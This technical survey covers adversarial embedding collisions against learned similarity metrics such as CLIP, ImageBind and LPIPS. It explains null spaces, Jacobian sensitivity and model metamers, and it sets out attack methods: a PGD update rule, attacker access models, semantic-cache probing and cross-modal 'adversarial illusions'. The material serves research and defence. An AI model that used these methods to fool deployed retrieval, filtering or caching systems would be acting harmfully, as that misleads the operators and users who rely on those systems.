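# Adversarial embedding collisions and attacks on learned similarity metrics

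## What a learned similarity metric measures and how it can be wrong

An adversarial embedding collision is a pair of inputs with different meanings, one of them deliberately built so that a neural network gives both the same or nearly the same vector. The network, called an encoder, turns a text, image or sound into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Engineers train encoders to give related inputs nearby embeddings, and many systems then use closeness as a proxy for similarity. For images alone, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, list uses including dataset filtering, image retrieval, detecting copyright infringement and assessing image quality. A learned similarity metric is any similarity score computed from a trained network's embeddings or the activity of its inner layers.

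### Encoders and contrastive training

Recent encoders cover several media. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) introduces an encoder with 744 million parameters that places text, images, video and audio, or any mixture of them, in a single space. Google's documentation page *Gemini Embedding 2 model* lists vector lengths from 128 to 3,072 numbers. A single number usually has no meaning that a person could name, and the useful information is in the whole vector's position relative to other vectors.

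The usual way to produce such a space is contrastive training, and the standard example is OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both return vectors of the same length, so a program can compare a photograph directly with a sentence.

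Each training step uses a batch of N image–caption pairs. The program embeds all the images and captions, scales every vector to length 1, and computes the cosine similarity (defined below) of each image with each caption. This gives N scores for true pairs and N² − N for wrong ones. For each image, the loss function converts the N caption scores into shares that add up to 1 and applies a penalty that grows as the true caption's share shrinks. It does the same for each caption across the images. Adjusting the weights to lower the penalty raises the cosine of true pairs and lowers that of wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included 32,768 true pairs and more than a billion wrong ones.

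*Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) groups CLIP with other models that have a separate encoder for each medium, and contrasts them with newer models that take in mixed media natively. The contrastive objective has remained in use through that change. EmbeddingGemma 2's training combines it with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one.

This loss depends only on the differences between the cosines in a batch. If every cosine rose by the same amount, the shares and the penalty would not change. Training therefore doesn't determine how high a cosine must be to count as "the same meaning", and whoever builds a system on the encoder has to pick a cut-off from examples.

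Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that a loss of this type splits into two terms as the number of wrong partners grows without limit. The first is smallest under perfect alignment, when both members of every true pair have identical embeddings. A true pair is any two samples that should have similar embeddings, such as two random crops of one picture. The second is smallest under perfect uniformity, when the embeddings of the data spread evenly over the hypersphere, the surface formed by all vectors of length 1, provided that some encoder can achieve this. Alignment means that the encoder discards whatever differs between the partners, such as where the crop fell. Engineers want this because a search engine works better when it ignores cropping.

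However, both terms are averages over the data. An average can be excellent even if a few inputs are embedded in the wrong place, and it does not constrain the embeddings of inputs unlike any in the data.

### Cosine similarity and L2 distance

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖u − v‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. For vectors of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, as multiplying out the square shows:

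‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For unit-length embeddings, a rule that accepts pairs with a cosine similarity of at least τ accepts exactly the pairs whose L2 distance is at most √(2 − 2τ).

Scaling vectors to length 1 can change which of them are closest. For example, a = (3, 4), b = (8, 6) and c = (1, 0) become (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The cosine of a and b is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Their squared distance after scaling is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96, so they are about 0.28 apart. For a and c, the cosine is 0.6 and the scaled distance is about 0.89. A cosine cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45, and under either rule b matches a and c does not. Without scaling, the distance is about 5.4 from a to b and about 4.5 from a to c, so raw L2 distance would rank c as closer to a.

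Croce and colleagues turn CLIP's cosine into a distance between images by taking √(1 − cos), which is the L2 distance between the embeddings, scaled to unit length, divided by √2. Without the square root, the distance between two images could be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. They call the result a pseudometric. Unlike a metric, which is zero only when its two arguments are the same, this distance is zero for any two images that share an embedding, whatever they show, so the definition itself allows collisions.

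### Two conditions and two errors

What should such a distance do? Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, gave two conditions that together suffice for a distance d(a, b) between images to agree with human observers:

- C1: d(a, b) is large when people see a large difference between a and b.
- C2: d(a, b) is small when people consider a and b similar.

A metric violates C1 when it rates two inputs as alike although people find them different (a false match), and C2 when it rates them as different although people find them alike (a false mismatch). Metrics that aren't learned make these errors too. Nobody notices when a photograph shifts by one pixel, but Kettunen and colleagues point out that the shift can increase the pixel-by-pixel L2 distance by an arbitrary amount. Such failures are much of the reason for using learned metrics such as LPIPS, which compares an image classifier's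 inner-layer activity on the two images.

Both conditions also apply to text and sound if we replace "see" with "judge". They also depend on the purpose of the comparison. Two newspaper reports of the same football match are duplicates for a reader who wants the score but separate works for a copyright lawyer, so no single distance can satisfy both.

To check a metric against people, researchers mostly use the two-alternative forced choice test (2AFC), where the task is to choose which of two images is more like a reference image. The metric picks the image with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. On NIGHTS, a dataset of synthetic images with human judgments, Croce and colleagues found that one ordinary CLIP model agreed with people 85.1% of the time without training for the task. But the test checks only rankings. A metric could rank every pair correctly and still give two unrelated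 images a cosine similarity of 0.95, as long as related images scored higher. A system that accepts matches above 0.9 would then accept the unrelated pair.

It is unrealistic to expect a metric to make no errors. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone with an aligned distance could classify every new input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example. The practical concerns are therefore how often a metric errs on ordinary inputs and whether an attacker can produce an error on demand. Accuracy on a test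 set helps estimate the error rate on ordinary inputs but is very little evidence of how the metric will hold up against an attacker.

### Collisions and adversarial examples

The word "collision" comes from hash functions, which compute a short, fixed-length key from data of any size. Two different inputs collide when they have the same key. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats embeddings as a "fuzzy" version of such keys. However, a secure hash function gives similar inputs unrelated keys, while a useful encoder gives them similar embeddings, so it is working as intended when two paraphrases have almost the same embedding. An embedding collision therefore also requires that the inputs differ in meaning.

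In the familiar kind of adversarial example, similar inputs produce different outputs. For instance, a classifier mislabels a picture of a cat after a change too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) describes collisions as the "inverse": dissimilar inputs with similar outputs. Tramèr and colleagues draw a parallel distinction for classifiers between sensitivity-based adversarial examples, where a small change alters the model's answer, and invariance-based ones, where a small change alters the correct answer but not the model's. An example of the second kind is a handwritten 3 that someone retouches until people read it as a 5, but which the classifier still labels 3.

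Collisions differ in how much the attacker may alter. In a free collision, the attacker starts from something unrelated to the target (random noise, a string of arbitrary words, an advertisement) and may change all of it. The result may look like nonsense, because only its embedding matters. In a bounded collision, the attacker starts from a particular image x and changes it imperceptibly, producing an image x′ whose embedding is close to that of a different image t. Researchers usually express "imperceptibly" as a numerical limit. One limit that Croce and colleagues use is that no pixel value may change by more than 4/255 of its range. Text has no direct equivalent, because words are discrete and any edit is visible, so attacks on text use other limits, such as preserving the meaning or keeping the sentence fluent.

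A bounded collision produces both errors together. Suppose the embeddings of x and t lie 1.2 apart, and the attacker brings the embedding of x′ within 0.1 of t's. By the triangle inequality, the embedding of x′ must then lie at least 1.1 from that of x. The metric gives a false match between x′ and t, and a false mismatch between x′ and x, even though x′ and x look identical. Every bounded collision of this sort therefore includes an ordinary adversarial example, while a free collision does not, because it need not resemble any original. An encoder whose embeddings barely moved under imperceptible changes would rule out the bounded collision in this example, but not a free one.

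Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack on a classifier can become trivial when there is no limit on how much the input may change, because the attacker can just pick a natural input that the model already gets wrong. Similarly, a large photo collection will contain a few unrelated pairs with high cosine similarity. A collision found without a limit on the change is stronger evidence of weakness when the attacker fixed the target in advance and came closer to it than a search through ordinary data would.

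### The proximity predicate and the attacker's access

Many systems reduce the score to a yes or a no. A proximity predicate is a test of whether an input's embedding lies within a set distance δ of a reference embedding. With f for the encoder and r for the reference input:

P(x) = yes if ‖f(x) − f(r)‖ ≤ δ, and no otherwise

For embeddings of length 1, this is the same test as cos(f(x), f(r)) ≥ τ with τ = 1 − δ²/2. Zhang and colleagues write the rule in the similarity form for semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse one when a new question's embedding is close enough to that of an earlier question. Some caches instead divide the embedding space into cells with hyperplanes and treat any two embeddings in the same cell as a match.

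A stricter threshold τ produces fewer false matches but more false mismatches. Which error an attacker seeks depends on what the system does when it finds a match. An attacker needs a false match to get through a door controlled by face recognition, but a false mismatch to upload an image that would be blocked for resembling a banned one.

How the attacker goes about it depends on access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system fully, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing of its inner workings and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. For similarity systems three situations matter:

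- **Weights.** The attacker can run the encoder and compute gradients through it. This is less exotic than it sounds. OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so anyone who attacks a system built on an unmodified copy can have them.
- **Queries only.** Some systems return a score, others just the final decision, and an attacker learns far less per query from a decision. A commercial embedding service returns more than either, namely the whole vector.
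- **A substitute encoder.** The attacker optimises an input against a different encoder whose weights are available and relies on transfer, the tendency of such inputs to work on other models too.

An attacker can combine these. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the target's weights, vectors or threshold. This attacker optimises on a public encoder and uses response times and repeated answers to infer whether the cache returned a stored reply.

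With gradients available, the standard search method for images is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack classifiers and to train sturdier ones. The attacker fixes a set S of allowed images and a quantity to reduce, which for a collision is the distance between the current image's embedding and the target's. Each step computes how that distance responds to every pixel, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that shrinks it, and returns the result to S, which under a per-pixel limit means clipping any pixel that moved too far. The attacker repeats this until the distance stops falling, often from several random starting points. In symbols, with step size α and Π for the return to S:

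x ← Π( x − α · sign ∇ₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² )

For a free collision, S is the set of all valid images. For a false mismatch, the attacker replaces t with the original image and the minus sign with a plus, so that each step increases the distance. The search cannot start at the original image, because the distance there is zero and the gradient of its square is zero too, so the attacker must first make a small random change to the image.

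## Why unrelated inputs can share an embedding

An embedding is usually much shorter than the input it comes from, so an encoder has to give some different inputs the same vector. Training heavily affects whether those inputs differ in meaning and whether anyone can find them.

### A linear encoder

Suppose an encoder multiplies a list of three numbers by a matrix W with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). It outputs the sum of the first two numbers and the sum of the last two, so (1, 2, 3) and (6, −3, 8) both give (3, 5). They differ by (5, −5, 5), which is five times (1, −1, 1). The vector (1, −1, 1) is in the null space of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero. Adding any multiple of it to an input leaves the embedding unchanged, so each embedding belongs to a line of inputs.

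An attacker who starts from an input x and wants a particular embedding t can calculate the smallest change that reaches it:

v = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(t − Wx)

For x = (1, 2, 3) and t = (6, 5), the gap t − Wx is (3, 0). WWᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse turns (3, 0) into (2, −1). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives v = (2, 1, −1), and the new input x + v = (3, 3, 2) has the embedding (6, 5). Adding c(1, −1, 1) to v gives the same embedding for any c, but the squared length of the change grows from 6 to 6 + 3c² because v is perpendicular to (1, −1, 1).

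W also stretches some directions more than others. It multiplies the length of (1, 2, 1) by √3, the length of (1, 0, −1) by 1 and the length of (1, −1, 1) by 0. These multipliers are the singular values of W. A small step along (1, 2, 1) moves the embedding more than an equally small step in any other direction, which helps in creating a false mismatch. A step of any size along (1, −1, 1) leaves the embedding unchanged, which produces a false match if people care about the difference between the two inputs.

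Deployed systems have null spaces as simple as this one. Many vision-language models shrink an image before encoding it, and shrinking is close to a linear map. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that the shrinking removes completely. One common method of halving an image's size removes the change made by adding the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1, or any whole-number multiple of it, to four neighbouring columns of pixels. In one of their pairs, one picture shows three marks to be counted and the other shows two, but the shrunken versions are identical bit for bit, so every encoder must give both the same embedding. All 45 pairs they built for three models collided exactly, and none of 147 controls did.

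The method works only at some sizes. Of 20 resizing configurations, 17 allowed it, all with whole-number ratios. The other three would have needed changes too large for an 8-bit pixel. Natural images seldom have a suitable size. Even after Cakiroglu and colleagues resized 200 benchmark images to fit, only 8 gave a pair with clearly legible marks.

### What counting proves

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while an embedding has a few hundred to a few thousand. At 8 bits per number, there are 2^1,204,224 possible images, but an embedding of 1,024 32-bit numbers can take at most 2^32,768 values. Vast numbers of images must therefore share exactly the same embedding, although nearly all of the possible images look like static.

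Apart from rounding, every continuous encoder whose output is shorter than its input gives some image, other than plain grey, exactly the same embedding as its photographic negative. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, by which any continuous map from the surface of a ball in n + 1 dimensions to lists of n numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. If the ball is centred on a plain grey image, opposite points are an image and its negative.

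But neither argument provides a way to find such a pair. Cryptographic hash functions have collisions by the same counting argument, and people rely on these functions because finding a collision is too hard. Encoders are different because an attacker can follow a gradient towards a collision.

Counting also proves little about short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are fewer texts of up to 2,000 tokens than possible values of a 1,024-number embedding, so each text could in principle have its own. Near collisions become unavoidable at shorter lengths. At most about 2^2,511 unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions can have pairwise cosines at or below 0.9, and there are more strings of 161 tokens than that, though most of them are gibberish.

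*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) audits the embeddings of DNA sequences for exact and near collisions, but cautions that a finite check of this kind cannot establish that an encoder is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same embedding. Even an injective encoder could be easy to attack, because a proximity predicate accepts any two embeddings whose distance is within its threshold.

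### Sensitive and insensitive directions in deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input x it behaves almost as if it were:

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + J(x)v

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. It plays the same role as W, but it varies with the input. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, computed it for ImageBind, which encodes several media as embeddings of 1,024 numbers. ImageBind's Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so its null space at any given image contains at least 149,504 independent directions, over 99% of the total.

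Salman and colleagues then measured how far the embedding moved per unit of change in the image. Steps in directions found by gradient descent towards a target embedding moved the image's embedding about a hundred times as far as steps in random directions, and about ten thousand times as far as steps in the null space.

Having more inputs than outputs accounts for only part of that contrast. If an encoder with 150,528 inputs and 1,024 outputs were equally sensitive along 1,024 directions and insensitive to all others, each sensitive direction would move the embedding about 12 times as far as a random one (the square root of 150,528/1,024). *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) examined seven trained image encoders, including CLIP. In these encoders, the Jacobian predicts that the most sensitive direction moves the embedding 130 to 220 times as far as a random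 one. By the same arithmetic, this one direction accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the encoder's total squared sensitivity.

Other measurements support this. *JLD* (2026), which uses an encoder's Jacobian to build a perceptual distance, found that 64 directions among the encoder's internal features accounted for 76.5% of the measured sensitivity. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, summarised the spread of sensitivity with an effective rank, the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of directions when all are equally sensitive and falls to 1 when a single direction dominates. For the matrix W above, it is about 1.87. On noise images, the effective rank averaged 30.9 across 26 vision encoders before training and 18.4 after, and it fell in every encoder. The estimates use a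 limited number of probe directions, so they are meaningful only for comparing encoders.

Chung and Kim attribute the concentration to the training losses. Most of these act on the Jacobian only through the directions that change the loss, leaving the others weakly constrained. They also found false matches without an attacker. In their test, an encoder had to pick the image with the same shapes in the same positions as a query image, but in different colours. The CLIP models scored between 12.6% and 13.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Two other encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, often gave both the right and wrong images a cosine similarity above 0.97.

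The Jacobian describes only a very small neighbourhood, though. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured changes to the image in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0–255 scale. Along random directions, the encoder's response departed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10% at a median distance of between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels. Along the most sensitive direction, the response soon flattened out. At about one grey level, CLIP's embedding had moved only about 2.5% as far as predicted (0.06% of the predicted squared distance). Along the less sensitive directions, the embedding moved farther than predicted.

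A direction that is null at x may not stay null a few grey levels away. This weakens Salman and colleagues' simple picture of an image sitting in a large flat region of inputs with the same embedding. It also means attackers can't compute the Jacobian once and solve for the answer, as they could with W. In practice, they recompute the gradient after each small step, as PGD does.

### The curvature of LPIPS

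LPIPS shows that a long feature vector does not remove the problem. The version built on the VGG classifier compares 64 numbers per pixel in its first layer alone, while an image has only three per pixel, so the number of dimensions does not force any collisions. Kettunen and colleagues measured how the distance grows when an image x changes by a small v. The distance is zero at v = 0 and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero. The leading term is therefore vᵀHv/2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A step of length s along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ raises the distance by about λs²/2.

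They compared LPIPS with E-LPIPS, their hardened version, which averages the distance over many random transformations of both images. To put the two on one scale, they divided all eigenvalues by the metric's mean eigenvalue:

| | LPIPS | E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4,540 | 375 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.0000055 | 0.0086 |
| Condition number (largest divided by smallest) | 112,000,000 | 25,600 |

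The figures are averages over ten images. For the last two rows, Kettunen and colleagues used smaller images and a weakened form of E-LPIPS, so the condition number is not the quotient of the two rows above it. They expected the full E-LPIPS to do even better.

A large eigenvalue permits a false mismatch, because a change too small to notice can add a lot to the distance, while a false match is possible when an eigenvalue is small, because the image can change a great deal with little effect on the distance. The step length needed to produce a given distance is proportional to 1/√λ. By this approximation, a step along the least sensitive direction of LPIPS can be about 10,600 times as long as one that adds the same distance along the most sensitive direction. For E-LPIPS the ratio is 160. The approximation would break down long before a step reached such a length, so the ratio indicates how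 unevenly the metric responds to small changes near an image. Only actual attacks on LPIPS can show how much an image can change while the distance stays small.

A small eigenvalue is a defect only when the metric is insensitive to a change that people notice. People fail to notice many other changes, and a good metric should be just as insensitive to those.

### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2018) examines whether classifiers are blind in this way. Its explanation begins with the training objective, which rewards a classifier for predicting the label. Once a few features suffice for that, the classifier gains nothing by representing the other features that also distinguish the classes.

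The information that an ordinary network's later layers discard is hard to examine. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network in which every step is invertible, so its final vector z has as many numbers as the image and determines the image exactly. The first 1,000 numbers in z are the logits, the scores from which the network computes the probabilities of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photo collection. The classifier does not use the remaining numbers, which they call nuisance variables.

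An invertible network can produce a collision without any search. Combining the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and running the network backwards gives an image with exactly the first image's logits. The resulting image looked like the second one, so the logits did not hold what makes a picture look like its class, and almost any content could go with any set of class probabilities.

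The network performed about as well on ImageNet as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%, so the result isn't due to a poor classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues also used gradient descent to reproduce it approximately on ResNet-152, a standard network. On handwritten digits, a new classifier that used only the nuisance variables was more accurate than the original one, so the network had kept information about the class that the original classifier did not use.

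They then modified the training to penalise the network whenever a second classifier could predict the class from the nuisance variables. After that, swapping nuisance variables changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. This supports their explanation, at least for digits.

Contrastive encoders are trained without class labels, but their objective also lets them discard information about the input. CLIP is trained only to match images with their captions within a batch, so its embeddings can lose any detail that doesn't help with that.

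### Model metamers

In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to models by adjusting white noise with gradient descent until its activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a natural image or sound. They kept a result only if the two sets of activations matched far more closely than those of random pairs of natural inputs, and the model gave both inputs the same label. They then tested whether people could recognise the results as the model had.

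People choosing among 16 categories did well on metamers from the early layers of ten image classifiers but performed near chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The pattern was the same for two speech-recognition networks, with listeners choosing among 793 words, and for four self-supervised image models. Self-supervised models learn without labels, so class labels can't be the only cause. Training classifiers on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, didn't make the late-layer metamers more recognizable.

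Other models also mostly failed to recognise the late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people could recognise too. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a model ignores is specific to that model. Consistent with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers matched to the late layers of several convolutional networks at once could look natural and recognisable, while those matched to a single network could not. In the linear example, a second encoder with a different null space would likewise rule out most of the collisions the first permits.

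Resistance to small perturbations turned out to be a different property from having recognisable metamers. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, made metamers more recognisable, but those from late layers were still less recognisable than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, not statistically significant). One would expect this if false mismatches and false matches arise from different directions. Making an encoder less sensitive removes some false mismatches but may leave false matches unchanged or even add to them, which is the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

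### Rival explanations

One explanation for these collisions is excessive invariance, in which the encoder discards information that distinguishes the inputs. Another is that the encoder relies on patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but that people don't use, such as a faint texture. It will then match any two images that share such a pattern, however different they look. A third explanation, based only on high-dimensional geometry, is that there are so many inputs and so few outputs that a small change to an input can always produce any chosen embedding.

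The geometric argument can be made precise for a linear encoder. Suppose the encoder is untrained, with n inputs, k outputs and randomly oriented sensitive directions. To give one image the embedding of another, an attacker has to remove only the part of their difference that lies along those k directions. On average, that part accounts for k/n of the difference's squared length. With k = 1,024 and n = 150,528, the change is about 8% as long as the difference between the images. If two photographs differ by 80 grey levels, a change of fewer than 7 would be enough.

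However, geometry can't be the whole explanation, because encoders with the same number of inputs and outputs vary widely in sensitivity. Training lowered the effective rank of all 26 encoders that Chung and Kim examined. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the strongest adversarial training they examined cut the mean squared sensitivity of a ResNet-50 by a factor of about 1,700. When they trained a smaller network on true labels, the embeddings of 85% of test images moved farther along random directions than the Jacobian predicted, but none did when they trained it on shuffled labels.

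Discarded information and predictive patterns are harder to separate, because a network sometimes discards information as a result of relying on a predictive pattern. Jacobsen and colleagues added to each training image of a digit a single pixel whose position gave away the label. A standard network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of images once the pixel was removed. It had learned to rely on the pixel and so ignored the digit. The two explanations suggest different remedies, either removing the pattern from the data or leaving it there and making the network represent the digit as well. The penalty on nuisance variables takes the second approach, and it reduced an invertible network's error on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

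Transfer between networks offers another test. Collisions that depend on patterns in the data should also work on other networks trained on that data. The metamers of Feather and colleagues mostly did not, which favours model-specific invariance. However, a metamer that starts as noise keeps whatever noise its own model is insensitive to, and this noise may change another model's response even if both models rely on the same patterns. Collisions that start from natural images would be a fairer comparison.

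Varying the embedding length k could test the geometric explanation directly. In the linear calculation, the smallest change an attacker needs to make to the image grows with √k, so making the embedding four times as long should double that change if the data and loss stay fixed. If the information the encoder discards matters more, a longer embedding should make little difference unless the loss also trains the encoder to use the extra dimensions for new information.

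## Moving an image or sound to a chosen point in embedding space

An attacker who has an encoder's weights can usually move the embedding of an image or recording close to almost any chosen point with a change too small for people to notice. The target can come from another medium, so the attacker can give a photograph of a bicycle nearly the same embedding as the sentence "a photo of a volcano".

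### The search step by step

The attacker computes the sentence's embedding t once and keeps it fixed. A program then looks for a small change δ to the photograph x that makes this loss as low as possible:

L(δ) = 1 − cos(f(x + δ), t)

If u is the photograph's current embedding and θ is its angle to t, the cosine rises fastest when u moves along

(t/‖t‖ − cos θ · u/‖u‖) / ‖u‖

This vector is perpendicular to u, because changing only the length of u doesn't affect the cosine. Its length is sin θ/‖u‖, so it shrinks as the embeddings approach the same direction. Backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation that also computes gradients during training, converts it into a gradient for every pixel. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so pixel values keep changing by the full step size even when the gradient is small. This search can start from the original photograph, unlike the search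 for a false mismatch.

With a limit of 16/255, a pixel value of 120 must stay between 104 and 136. Even much smaller limits leave an attacker a lot of freedom. With a limit of 1/255 and an ordinary 8-bit file, the attacker can raise or lower each value by one, or leave it unchanged. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this allows 3^150,528 versions, which people would find practically impossible to tell apart.

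The search ends after a fixed number of steps or as soon as the system under attack produces the desired output. An attacker who stops at the first success gets a pair that only just passes, but further steps can bring the pair much closer in embedding space.

### Matching one image's features to another's

The method is older than CLIP. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered a source image until its activity in a chosen layer of an image classifier resembled that of a different "guide" image. They changed no pixel by more than 10 of 255 levels. For 100 random pairs of images, they matched a late layer of 4,096 numbers in the network Caffenet. Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases, although the optimisation did not use labels.

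Under the same limit, the altered image was on average 12% as far from the guide in that layer as the source was. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. Sabour and colleagues found that these altered images sat among the guide's neighbours much as natural images do, unlike adversarial images made only to change a label. A filter that looks for unusually placed embeddings would therefore have little to detect.

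"Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations" tested whether a linear approximation of the network could explain the result. It computed the Jacobian once at the source image and optimised against that fixed approximation. The images this produced stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide image in embedding space, while the full search reduced the distance to 50% or less in most layers.

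Sabour and colleagues also attacked networks with random weights. When the weights were orthonormal, meaning each layer's weight vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another, the remaining distance was again 12%. With ordinary random weights it was 26%. This supports the geometric explanation of collisions, since an untrained network has learned no patterns and discarded nothing through training. The result comes from only one architecture, though, and the method sometimes failed on others. Low-resolution images and handwritten characters often needed changes large enough to reveal traces of the guide. After Caffenet was fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search often ended without getting near the guide.

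Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, applied the idea to image search. Their motive was privacy. Someone may want to know whether a personal photograph is in a search engine's index without uploading the photograph. They started from a picture of a flower and minimised

1 − cos(f(x), f(target)) + λ‖x − flower‖²

The last term penalises changes to the flower instead of strictly limiting the change to each pixel. Even with λ = 0, the final image still looked like the flower rather than the target, because the search settled on a solution near its starting point. Raising λ to 10 reduced the average squared change to about a twentieth, but the average cosine similarity with the target fell from 0.990 to 0.767.

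When the search engine used exactly the network and settings the attacker had optimised for, the average cosine was 1.000. On a benchmark of Paris landmarks, searches with the altered flowers and with the real queries both had an average precision of 41.3. Optimising one image took 1.9 seconds on a single graphics processor. The attack also worked when Tolias and colleagues did not know how the engine condensed the network's features into one vector, as long as they optimised for several possible methods at once. It failed on an unseen network, where images optimised jointly for two other networks lowered average precision from 54.0 to 6.6.

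### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to targets in a different medium in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They call an image or recording an illusion if it seems unchanged to people but its embedding is close to that of an unrelated input in another medium. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which both embed images, sound and text in one space. They took 100 inputs from each of four datasets and assigned each input a random target, so the attacker could not pick easy pairs. They then ran PGD for 7,500 steps to minimise 1 − cos between the input's embedding and the target's.

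They measured success with zero-shot classification, which gives an image the label whose text embedding is closest. The table shows their results for ImageNet photographs. For genuine pairs, the percentage is the share of images that received their own label, and in the other rows it is the share that received the attacker's label.

| | ImageBind: mean cosine | ImageBind: labelled | AudioCLIP: mean cosine | AudioCLIP: labelled |
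|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pairs, unaltered | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Random pairs, unaltered | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Random pairs, limit 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Random pairs, limit 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Random pairs, limit 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

When changes were limited to one grey level, both encoders matched altered images to false labels more reliably than they matched unaltered images to true ones.

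Sound was nearly as easy to attack. In ImageBind, genuine pairs of recordings and captions had a mean cosine of 0.21. An attack that could change the recording by at most 0.05 raised the mean for false pairs to 0.86, and the attacker's caption ranked first for 99% of the altered recordings. ImageBind's training included no pairs of sound and text. It learned to relate the two only by learning to relate each to images, and the attack still worked.

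Small changes worked less well on thermal images. Changes of up to 1/255 raised the success rate only from 32% to 39% in a test with two possible labels, but changes of up to 8/255 raised it to 100%.

### What a stricter threshold does

Raising the threshold, the usual response to false matches, makes things worse here because it rejects genuine pairs before false ones. The cosines of genuine pairs in ImageBind average about 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.4 would reject nearly all of them. It would still accept nearly all the false pairs made under a limit of 4/255, whose cosines average 0.87.

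Rejecting suspiciously high scores would catch some of these pairs, but only if the attacker kept searching after the attack had succeeded. In another experiment, Zhang, Jha and colleagues stopped the search once the label changed. The false pairs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.26, slightly below that of genuine pairs, and the attack still succeeded on 98% of images.

A genuine image-caption pair has a low cosine because the image and caption are in different media. Two copies of one photograph have a cosine of 1, which a false pair can equal but not exceed. The flower images of Tolias and colleagues had a cosine of 1.000 with their targets, so they could have passed even a threshold strict enough to accept only exact copies.

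### Why one altered input misleads many tasks

Many systems pass an input through an encoder and give only the embedding to the next component, such as a classifier, a search index or an image generator. If an altered photograph had exactly the same embedding as a sentence, none of these components could distinguish the two. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which components a system has, and the attack will also work on components added later.

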